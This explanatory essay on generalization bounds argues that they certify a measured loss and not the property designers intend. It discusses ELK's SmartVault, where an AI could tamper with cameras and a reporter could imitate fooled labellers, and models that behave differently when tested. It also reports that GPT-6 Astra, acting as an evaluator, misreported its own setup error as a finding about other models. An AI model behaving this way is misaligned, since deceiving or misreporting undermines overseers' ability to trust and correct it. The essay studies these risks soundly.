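# Why generalization bounds certify the measured loss and not the property designers want

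## What a generalization bound proves

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it was fitted to. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970 and Leslie Valiant approached from computer science in 1984. A bound covers cases that nobody has looked at yet, while a score describes only the cases it was measured on.

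Whoever applies the theorem decides what counts as doing worse by picking a loss, a rule that turns each output of the model into a number. The bound concerns the average of that number. Sometimes the choice is obvious. A postal service that sorts letters by machine wants few misread digits, and it can count them. People who build AI systems often face a harder choice. They may want a model that gives no harmful answers, but no formula computes harm, so they choose a loss they can compute, which the bound then covers, and hope that it tracks what they want.

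### Examples, losses and risks

An example is a pair (x, y). The input x might be a photograph or a question, and the label y is its recorded answer. A model h is a function that maps each input x to an output h(x). Training is any procedure that picks one model from many candidates by fitting it to examples. In a neural network, the candidates differ in their weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions) that determine how the network computes its output.

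The measured loss ℓ(h(x), y) compares the output with the label. The most common choice for classification is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ, and its average is simply the error rate. For n examples in hand, the sample, the empirical risk is the average

R_emp(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

and anyone with the model and the data can compute it. The measured risk R_meas(h) is the expected value of the same loss on a new example from the same source. Nobody can compute that one, because nobody knows the probabilities with which the source produces its examples. The difference R_meas − R_emp is the generalization gap.

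Most bounds on the gap have the form that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, R_meas is at most R_emp plus a complexity term. Valiant called such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the 1 − δ and "approximately" to the complexity term. When R_emp and the complexity term can both be computed from the data, the result is a numerical certificate. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

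The probability in that statement is over the draw of the sample: the theorem guarantees that the chance of drawing a sample that leads to a false certificate is at most δ. Once the sample is drawn, the certificate is either true or false. A small gap also does not make a model good, because the gap does not indicate how large the two risks are, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. For example, a model that errs on 90% of the sample can have a tight certificate that bounds its true error rate at 91%.

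### Deriving the bound for a finite set of models

Start with a single model h, fixed before anyone draws the sample, and a loss between 0 and 1. The n losses are then independent random numbers in that interval, each with mean R_meas(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average falls far below the mean:

Pr[ R_meas(h) ≥ R_emp(h) + t ] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The proof is short and shows every way the bound uses the loss. For any s > 0, if the average loss falls short of R_meas by t or more, then the exponential of s times the sum of the differences R_meas − ℓ_i is at least e^(snt). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches a times its mean with probability at most 1/a, so the chance of a shortfall is at most e^(−snt) times the mean of the exponential. Since the losses are independent, that mean is a product of n separate means. Since each loss lies in an interval of length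 1, each of these n factors is at most e^(s²/8). The chance of a shortfall is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest when s = 4t.

Training breaks the premise of this argument because it uses the sample to pick the model. Suppose 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. On average, one of them gets all ten right. If we pick that person after marking the answers, we learn nothing about how they will do on the next ten questions.

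The repair is to make the inequality hold for all candidates at once, so that it no longer matters how training chose among them. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this by sharing out the permitted failure probability δ. Before seeing the sample, assign each candidate a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights form the prior. Allow candidate h a failure probability of P(h)·δ, and solve e^(−2nt²) = P(h)·δ for t:

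t(h) = √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any candidate at all exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of all the P(h)·δ, which is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every candidate, including the one that training picked,

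R_meas(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

With M candidates of equal weight, ln 1/P(h) is ln M, a term Alquier attributes to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. A designer can instead give more weight to the models they expect to do well. This makes the complexity term smaller for those models but leaves less weight for the others, whose terms grow.

Suppose a code fixed in advance describes the trained model in 1,000 bits. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior, and ln 1/P(h) is 1,000 · ln 2, or about 693. If δ is 0.05 and the model errs on 5% of a sample of 10,000 examples, the complexity term is √(696/20,000), or about 18.7 percentage points, and the bound on the error rate is 23.7%. With 100,000 examples and the same sample error, the bound is 10.9%. A decoder also has to know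 where the description stops, and Lotfi and colleagues' allowance for this would raise the 23.7% bound to 23.8%.

| Description of the model | Bound with 10,000 examples | Bound with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (model fixed before the sample) | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 bits | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 bits | 63.9% | 23.6% |
| 100,000 bits | over 100% | 63.9% |

The entry over 100% is a vacuous bound, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% whatever the data. The top row is for a model tested on examples that were not used in its training. Walker and Lomuscio (2024) observe in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* that the term for the number of candidates drops out in this case.

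Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give two reasons to use the methods in the lower rows instead of a held-out test. Data is hard to set aside when labels are scarce, and a held-out score offers little insight into which features of a model make it generalize. When labels are plentiful and only a certificate is needed, the held-out test is hard to improve on.

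### Three other ways to charge for complexity

The complexity term in the finite bound depends on the one model that training picked. In the older approach of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, it depends on the whole set of candidates, which can be infinite. A set of two-class models shatters m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them, some model in the set produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the largest m for which the set shatters some m inputs. Straight lines that divide a plane, for example, have VC dimension 3. The complexity term grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to n. A model set with few parameters can still have a large VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*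 (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers networks made of rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It proves that their VC dimension grows at most in proportion to W·L·log W, for W weights in L layers, and constructs networks that nearly reach this limit. The VC dimension of a network therefore quickly exceeds the number of training examples. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous, according to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017).

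PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single trained model with a probability distribution Q over models, and the user draws a model from Q at random for each prediction. They replace ln 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over models drawn from Q, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. One version, which follows from the theorem that Dziugaite and Roy use, adds √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ) to the average empirical risk under Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is ln 1/P(h) again. The bound is tighter when many neighbouring settings of the weights do about equally well, because Q can then spread over them and stay closer to P. Dziugaite and Roy searched for such a Q around networks they had trained on a two-class version of MNIST, and obtained bounds of 16% to 22%. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks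 with far more weights than training examples, but they were still loose, since the error measured on held-out data was no more than about 3%.

Compression bounds keep the single model and take the prior from a code, as in the worked example. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to compute one. Train a model by any method, compute its empirical risk, measure the size of the compressed file that stores it, and substitute both numbers into the formula. Every network on a computer can be stored in a finite file, so the restriction to countably many candidates excludes none of them. The hard part is making the file small enough. A million weights at 16 bits each take up 16 million bits, and with 10,000 examples the complexity term would exceed 2,300%. Wilson cites a 2022 result that brought the bound for a network with millions of weights down to 16.6%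 error, at 95% confidence, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Lotfi and colleagues later applied the method to language models.

Researchers disagree about whether compression bounds show that simple models are more likely to be right. Wilson holds that description length gives a precise sense in which enormous networks are simple, and that this accounts for their good performance on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that description length depends on the encoding, so there is no fact about which individual models are simple, and that no theorem ties such simplicity to generalization. The derivation above seems to me compatible with much of both positions. A theorem does tie the generalization gap to code length, under any code fixed before seeing the data. But the theorem would hold equally well under a code that gave the shortest codewords to the most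 convoluted models. A badly chosen code makes the bound loose but never false. The complexity term is small only if the trained model turns out to be short in the code chosen in advance.

### Where the loss enters the proof

The derivation uses only two properties of the losses, their independence and their range from 0 to 1, and it uses both in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Independence lets the mean of the exponential split into n factors, and the range limits each factor. (A loss with a range of Δ multiplies the complexity term by Δ.) Independence depends on how the examples were produced. Lotfi and colleagues treat whole documents as their examples because neighbouring words in a text depend on one another. The union bound and the prior don't use the loss. No step in the argument depends on what the loss measures or whether the labels are correct.

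A generalization bound can be proved without assuming that the loss measures anything worth knowing. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated premises. Its complexity term is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random plus and minus signs. The theorem treats the losses as a family of functions from data points to real numbers. It requires these functions to be bounded and measurable (a technical condition that makes their averages well defined), and the data points to be independent draws from one distribution. The formalization also brought out conditions that textbooks usually leave implicit, but these concern the measurability of a maximum over uncountably many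 models.

The bound therefore holds even for an absurd loss. Suppose the loss for a model that answers questions is 0 when its answer has an even number of letters and 1 when the number is odd. This loss lies between 0 and 1, and independent questions give independent losses. If a model trained on this loss has a 1,000-bit description, and 5% of its answers to 10,000 sample questions have an odd number of letters, then, at 95% confidence, at most 23.7% of its answers to new questions will too. This bound is as valid as the one for the error rate and has the same value, and it would not change if every answer contained dangerous advice.

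An ordinary model, with no training on letter counts, would presumably produce odd counts about half the time. With the same description length, its certificate would be 68.7%, which is also true. Somebody could also certify one model for both letter counts and correct answers on the same sample, and by the union bound both certificates would hold with probability at least 90%.

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, comes close to this with real networks. They replaced the labels in an image collection with random ones and left the rest of the learning problem unchanged. Standard networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new images. The bound holds here too. With ten equally likely random labels, R_meas is 90% and R_emp is close to zero, so the complexity term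 has to cover the difference. Except on the unlucky fraction δ of samples, this means that describing the network in a code fixed beforehand takes roughly 2.3 bits or more per training image.

Random labels and letter counts are both meaningless, but random labels lead to a large bound, while letter counts can lead to a small one because a model can learn to count letters. A small bound is therefore good evidence that training found a regularity in the measured loss that carries over to new examples, but it is no evidence that anybody cares about that regularity.

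Lamb and colleagues certify models that judge whether other models' responses are safe, using a loss that is clearly relevant to what designers want. Their bound requires a prior and a decoder that do not depend on the sample, independent examples from the distribution they certify, and a loss between 0 and 1. The letter-count loss would meet all of these conditions, so a human reader has to recognize that it is a bad basis for a safety certificate. Let R_prop be the expected loss when the intended property itself determines each score. The specification gap R_prop − R_meas does not appear in the derivation.

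All of these bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the sample, so Lamb and colleagues call for recomputing the bound whenever a change in deployment alters that source. From here on, we assume the source stays the same, to isolate any mismatch between the loss and the property designers want.

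## The error term a generalization bound does not cover

The risk that designers care about splits into three parts:

R_prop = R_emp + (R_meas − R_emp) + (R_prop − R_meas)

This identity holds for every model and every loss because R_emp and R_meas cancel on the right-hand side. The sample gives R_emp, and the bound limits the generalization gap, R_meas − R_emp. The remaining term is the specification gap, R_prop − R_meas, which can be positive or negative. It is negative, for example, if careless graders often mark a model's correct answers as wrong.

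More data tightens the limit on the generalization gap and does nothing else. Take the earlier model with a 1,000-bit description and 5% errors on its sample, and suppose its specification gap is 8 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, R_meas is at most 23.7%, so R_prop is at most 31.7%. With 100,000 examples the limit on R_prop is 18.9%, and with ten million it is 13.6%. No sample size brings it below 13%. (Retraining on a larger sample may produce a different model with a different specification gap, but nothing in the theorem makes the new gap smaller.)

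Statistical learning theory has another three-way split, which covers only the ways a trained model can fall short of the best possible R_meas. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes optimization error, where the training algorithm stops before finding the best fit to the sample; estimation error, where the best fit to the sample is not the best fit to the source; and approximation error, where no candidate model is flexible enough. Unlimited computing power, data and model size would remove all three and make R_meas as low as it can go, but the specification gap would remain. This is why Maier and colleagues treat a badly specified objective as a separate problem.

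### What wrong labels do to a yes/no certificate

For yes/no labels, the rate of wrong labels limits the specification gap. Suppose reviewers record whether each chatbot reply is harmful, and a model learns to predict their verdicts. Let y be the recorded verdict on a reply and y* the true one, and let ρ be the probability that they differ on a new example. The measured loss counts the model's disagreements with y, and the property loss counts its disagreements with y*.

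With only two possible verdicts, the model is wrong about the truth when exactly one of two things happens: the model departs from the record, or the record departs from the truth. If both happen, the two reversals cancel and the model is right. Let c be the probability that both happen. Then

R_prop = R_meas + ρ − 2c

Since c cannot be negative, R_prop is at most R_meas + ρ. And since c cannot exceed either R_meas or ρ, R_prop is at least the difference between them:

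|R_meas − ρ| ≤ R_prop ≤ R_meas + ρ

Suppose R_meas is 5% and ρ is 8%. If the model disagrees with the record only where the record is wrong, then c is 5% and R_prop is 3%. If it disagrees only where the record is right, then c is zero and R_prop is 13%. A model that fits the labels perfectly has an R_prop of 8%, because it repeats every mistake the reviewers make.

| Measured risk, with 8% of labels wrong | Lowest possible property risk | Highest possible property risk |
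|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 3% | 13% |
| 8% | 0% | 16% |
| 20% | 12% | 28% |

A model that always gave the true verdict would be in the 8% row, since it would disagree with the record every time the record was wrong. Ranking models by measured risk would put it below a model that copied the reviewers perfectly. A tight certificate can even guarantee that a model makes errors. If it shows that R_meas is at most 5% while 8% of the labels are wrong, the model must give the wrong verdict at least 3% of the time.

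If each record had the same 8% chance of being wrong, whatever the reply, no model could predict the mistakes or have a measured risk below 8% on new replies. A risk of 5% therefore means that the reviewers err in some regular way and that the model has learned part of the pattern. Perhaps they tend to pass dangerous advice when it is politely worded.

### Two worlds with the same data

No theorem can lower the upper limit without further information. To see why, imagine two worlds with the same model, fixed before anyone draws the sample, which is the easiest kind to certify. In both worlds, the same replies arrive with the same probabilities, the reviewers record the same verdicts, the model disagrees with the recorded verdict on 5% of replies, and 8% of the recorded verdicts are wrong.

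- In world A, the wrong records include every one from which the model departs, so R_prop is 3%.
- In world B, all the wrong records are among those that the model matches, so R_prop is 13%.

The worlds differ only in the true verdicts, which nobody has recorded.

Let U be any upper limit on R_prop computed from the data that is valid with probability at least 95% in both worlds. In world B, U must be at least 13% on at least 95% of samples. Samples have the same distribution in world A, so U is also at least 13% on at least 95% of samples there, even though the model errs on only 3% of replies. This holds whether U comes from VC dimension, PAC-Bayes, compression or a theorem not yet found. An infinite sample would not help, because it would determine R_meas exactly but still leave both worlds possible.

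In both worlds, the user is assumed to know ρ. Otherwise, the user also has to allow for a world in which every record is wrong. In that world R_prop is 95%, and it would be 100% for a model that fitted the labels perfectly. So a user who assumes nothing about the reviewers can prove nothing useful about harm, however small the certified loss.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models, with the true verdicts fixed and the model varying. Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses about a model's alignment equivalent under a test if both assign the same probability to every possible set of test results. No rule based only on the results can tell such hypotheses apart, even if they imply very different behaviour elsewhere. The paper's main theorem concerns models that respond to signs that they are being tested,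 and it depends on assumptions about what such models can do and what evaluators can observe. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that tests remain useful for finding violations. A failed test rules out the hypothesis that the model never fails.

The way out is to add something that links the label to the property, either an assumption or extra data. Knowing ρ is one such link, because it excludes the world where all the records are wrong. A stronger one is the assumption that reviewers err at random, with the same probability ρ on every reply. World B then drops out, because its reviewers make mistakes only where the model agrees with them. For ρ below one half, the formula for R_prop now has a single solution:

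R_prop = (R_meas − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

With R_meas at 10% and ρ at 8%, this gives 2.4%, whereas the inequality alone allows anything from 2% to 18%. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption about the reviewers. That assumption can be partly checked, because a measured risk clearly below ρ refutes it. Designers who want to assume less can pay for trusted verdicts on some of the examples and use them to estimate the label errors.

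### A reporter that tells the truth and one that imitates people

A model can learn to match labels by learning about the people who wrote them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery guard a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage.

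Tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake would produce good-looking footage. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train an added component, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations that people fully understand, for instance ones where a weak AI chose the actions and any tampering was plain to see. At least two reporters would do perfectly on such examples:

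- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and works out whether that point is inside the vault or in a robber's bag.
- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Wherever the human labels are right, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

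Adding the subtle cases to the training data does not help designers select the translator. If the cases are left out, the certificate does not apply to them, because they come from a different source. If they are included, their labels are wrong, because the tampering also fools the people who write the labels. Suppose this happens in 8% of all cases. The simulator then has a measured risk of zero and a property risk of 8%, while the translator has a measured risk of 8% and a property risk of zero. Christiano and colleagues note that any human mistake in the labels favours the simulator. A certificate based on those labels would also favour it.

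The SmartVault is a counterexample to a training method, and Christiano and colleagues do not estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator. They say it is not obvious which reporter the training would find when the labels contain no mistakes.

### Networks that tie on the test

Ties of this kind also occur among real networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with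 a D of ten days and a β of 0.7 per day with a D of two days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and under 5% with the second.

In their main experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for image recognition, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

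The pixelation result can be described as a change of loss rather than a change in the source of the examples, which the argument here holds fixed. Suppose designers want a network that still recognizes objects after pixelation. For each photograph from the original source, let the property loss be 1 if the network misclassifies the pixelated version and 0 otherwise. The photographs and their labels stay the same. R_meas is about 24% for all 50 networks and R_prop averages about 80%, so the specification gap averages about 56 points, and its size depends on the random seed. A certificate on the ordinary error rate could be accurate for every one of these networks and still not help designers choose among them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted accuracy on the altered ones, and the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero.

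A larger image model did much better on altered photographs, but accuracy still varied among its copies. The 30 copies, which started from the same pretrained weights, averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On photographs with altered contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and adapted each version 20 times to each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, scoring how similar two sentences are, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and compared these ratings with the share of women in each occupation in US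 employment statistics. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes far more than others with similar test scores.

The result was less clear in a study of ten networks that classify skin conditions. Sampling noise could explain most of the extra variation within groups of patients with the same skin type. One skin type was an exception, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

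D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong behaviour lowers the measured loss. An earlier study found a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because those marks predict the label, a classifier that ignored them would have a higher measured loss, and retraining with a new seed should produce the same fault. Fixing it requires a different loss or different data. With underspecification, a model with the intended behaviour may exist among those that tie for the lowest loss, but nothing in the loss favours it over the others. Training then needs an added constraint to choose among them, and they found that adding one need not reduce accuracy on the original test.

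These networks are small by current standards, but the argument does not depend on their size. Maier and colleagues point out that any finite sample leaves learning underspecified, because far more models fit the sample than are optimal for the source.

### Equal scores on an index, unequal strengths

More recent evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark results into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Although their overall scores were close, the models had opposite strengths. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

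Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the share of rubric items that a model's output meets, using the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 nearly tied on the index and also tied on this work, with both averaging 65%.

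Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer versions of both models and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees. A leading score on the index therefore does not mean that a model can take over the work.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why performance on benchmarks differs from performance on real work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself. Real tasks also require judgment that may not show in the final answer. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the tested models too small a text allowance, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

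This comparison isolates the specification gap less well than the pixelated photographs do, because the index and the staff tasks differ in both the source of their problems and how they are scored. The rubric is also a measure that people wrote, and it covers only one employer. Still, for a company that wants to hand over work, the rubric is much closer to the intended property than the index is.

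### Whether alignment generalizes as ability does

Many researchers who worry about advanced AI think that training on a flawed loss still produces ability but may select against alignment, which roughly means that a model pursues the aims its designers intended. Ability lowers almost any loss, because a model that understands its situation better is better at predicting both the correct labels and the labellers' mistakes. Alignment lowers the loss only where the labels reward it. Where the labels are wrong, an aligned model has a higher loss than one that has learned what the labellers will say, as with the truthful model in the 8% row of the table.

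The second part of the argument concerns what happens after training. If a capable model has a mistaken belief about chemistry, its experiments will fail, and it has reason to correct the belief whatever its aims are. But if its aims are slightly off, succeeding at them gives it no sign that anything is wrong, so the error will persist unless people notice and step in.

One reply is that alignment may take much less learning, because a capable model must already contain a great deal of information about what people want. Training would only have to make the model act on that information, which might take few examples. Feedback from people also shapes a model's aims, just as the outside world shapes its beliefs. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that alignment is too complicated to learn, but it is weaker when the feedback is wrong, since feedback from people who have been fooled trains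 the model towards their mistaken beliefs.

Another reply is that training does not choose evenly among the models that fit the data. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and the intended behaviour may be the simple one. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight for the SmartVault, because the predictor already represents what is going on and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that into human language. If so, the network's bias towards simplicity would supply the link between label and property that the two-world argument requires.

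But simplicity can also favour the wrong model. Maier and colleagues describe a vision model that learned to associate insects with the leaves behind them, and they attribute such shortcuts to the same simplicity bias that helps networks find general solutions. Which reporter is simpler depends largely on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones, since distant concepts need a long translation. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. It also discusses a proposed remedy, which rewards a reporter if its answers vary with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. A reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the footage. Its answers would then vary as required but still omit what the predictor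 had inferred about the diamond.

A rough calculation shows how much a preference for simplicity could help if the translator were the simpler reporter. Suppose training picks the reporter that gives the shortest full description of the labels, which consists of the reporter's code plus a list of the examples where it disagrees with the label. (Real training resembles this only loosely.) If the labels contain no mistakes, neither reporter needs a list, and training picks the one with the shorter code. If tampering has fooled the labellers in 8% of cases, the translator needs a list and the human simulator does not. The list takes about 0.4 bits per training example, or 4,000 bits for 10,000 examples, so training picks the translator only if its code is at least 4,000 bits shorter than the simulator's. With a million examples, it would have to be about 400,000 bits shorter. The translator's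 advantage in code length is fixed, but its list grows with the data, so the larger sample that tightens the bound also makes training more likely to pick the human simulator.

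## From training loss to error rate, where a theorem supplies the link

The postal service that wants few misread digits can count them, but it trains its network on a smoother loss and relies on the error rate to follow. Even here, the training loss differs from the loss that matters, though a theorem shows that when the training loss is low, the error rate is low too.

### Why networks do not train on the error count

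In a task with two labels, +1 and −1, the model computes a score f(x), which can be any real number, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The margin is α = y·f(x), where y is the true label. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The 0–1 loss counts errors, which occur only when the margin is zero or less.

A network learns by gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A slight change usually moves no score across zero, so the number of errors stays the same and doesn't show which way to change the weights. The error count is a step function of the scores, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Finding the fewest errors by any method is NP-hard for several common kinds of model, so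 nobody knows a fast method for every large case. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, give this difficulty as the reason for minimizing a surrogate loss instead.

A surrogate φ(α) slopes where the 0–1 loss is flat. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), and AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, e^(−α). Two other surrogates are the squared loss, (1 − α)², and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−α)), whose multiclass version, cross-entropy, is the usual choice for neural networks. All four are convex, meaning the curve never rises above a straight line between any two of its points. If the score is also linear in the weights, gradient descent on such a loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

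Let R_φ(f) be the expected surrogate loss on a new example, and R_01(f) the expected 0–1 loss, which is the error rate. A generalization bound can limit either one, but it does not establish what a small R_φ implies about R_01.

### A surrogate that lies above the error count

The hinge loss is at least 1 on every error and never below 0, so it is at least as large as the 0–1 loss on every example and therefore on average. If the expected hinge loss is at most 0.12, the error rate is at most 12%. Squared and exponential loss are also at least as large as the 0–1 loss on every example. Logistic loss is only 0.69 at a margin of zero, but dividing it by ln 2 raises that value to 1, so the scaled loss also bounds the error rate.

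Domination is simple but loose. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári illustrate this with a single input whose label is random. If the label is +1 with probability 80%, the best prediction errs 20% of the time, but the lowest possible expected hinge loss is 0.40, so domination can never prove an error rate below 40%. If the label is a fair coin flip, the limit is 100%, which is vacuous. Both limits are twice the best possible error rate, and more data or better training does not remove this factor of two.

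Someone who only needs a certificate for a finished model can train on hinge loss, count the errors on the sample and certify the error rate directly. For the model with a 1,000-bit description and 5% errors on 10,000 examples, this gave an upper bound of 23.7%. If scores lie between −1 and 1, bounding the error rate through the hinge loss would give at least 42%, because the hinge loss then ranges from 0 to 2, which doubles the complexity term. Its sample average is also at least 5%.

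Counting errors does not explain, however, why lowering the surrogate should have produced few errors, or whether further training will keep reducing them.

### How calibration converts one excess risk into another

The excess risk of a model is its risk minus the lowest risk that any function of the input could reach. Write R*_01 and R*_φ for these lowest values. R*_01 is above zero whenever the same input can come with different labels. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, prove that for every model and every source of examples

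ψ(R_01(f) − R*_01) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ

where the function ψ depends only on the surrogate.

To find ψ, start with one input and let η be the probability that its label is +1. A score of α then has an expected surrogate loss of

C(α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α)

Suppose η is above one half. Predicting −1 instead of +1 raises the chance of an error from 1 − η to η, an increase of θ = 2η − 1. The same mistake raises the surrogate loss by at least the lowest C(α) among scores that give the wrong prediction, minus the lowest C(α) among all scores. A surrogate is calibrated if this difference is positive for every η other than one half. For a convex calibrated surrogate, the best score that gives the wrong prediction is zero (or just above it when the likelier label is −1), where C is φ(0), so ψ(θ) is φ(0) minus the lowest C(α). Because ψ is convex, the inequality still holds after averaging over all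 inputs.

For the hinge loss, C(α) is 1 − θα when the score α lies between −1 and 1. It falls from 1 at α = 0 to 1 − θ at α = 1, so ψ(θ) = θ. For squared loss, C(α) is 1 − 2θα + α². It falls from 1 at α = 0 to its minimum of 1 − θ² at α = θ, so ψ(θ) = θ².

| Surrogate | ψ(θ) | Limit on excess error at an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 | Limit at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
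| Squared | θ² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 | 0.014 |

With an excess risk of 0.01, a model trained on hinge loss has an error rate within one percentage point of the lowest possible, while one trained on squared loss may be up to ten points above it. Because the scale of a loss is arbitrary, comparing these limits at one value of excess risk does not rank the losses. How fast each limit shrinks as excess risk falls does not depend on scale. To halve the limit, excess risk must fall to half its value under hinge loss and to a quarter under squared loss.

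The excess error can reach the full ten points. Suppose every input has the label +1 with probability 55%, and the model gives every input a score of zero, which counts as a prediction of −1. It errs 55% of the time instead of 45%, an excess of 0.10. Its expected squared loss is 1, only 0.01 above the lowest possible value of 0.99. Under hinge loss, the same model would have an excess risk of 0.10, so the mistake would be much easier to see. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no larger ψ would be valid for all sources of examples.

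Near-ties like this one make the squared-loss limit weak. If the more likely label has a probability of at least 75% on every input, then θ is at least 0.5. Each wrong prediction adds θ to the error and at least θ² to the squared loss, so the excess error is at most twice the excess risk. An excess risk of 0.01 then limits the excess error to 0.02. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a general version for sources where near-ties are rare but not absent.

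### When training can reach only some functions

The theorem compares the trained model with the best function of any kind, but training searches only a limited set H of functions. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári point out that calibration then gives no simple bound on how far a model is from the best one in H.

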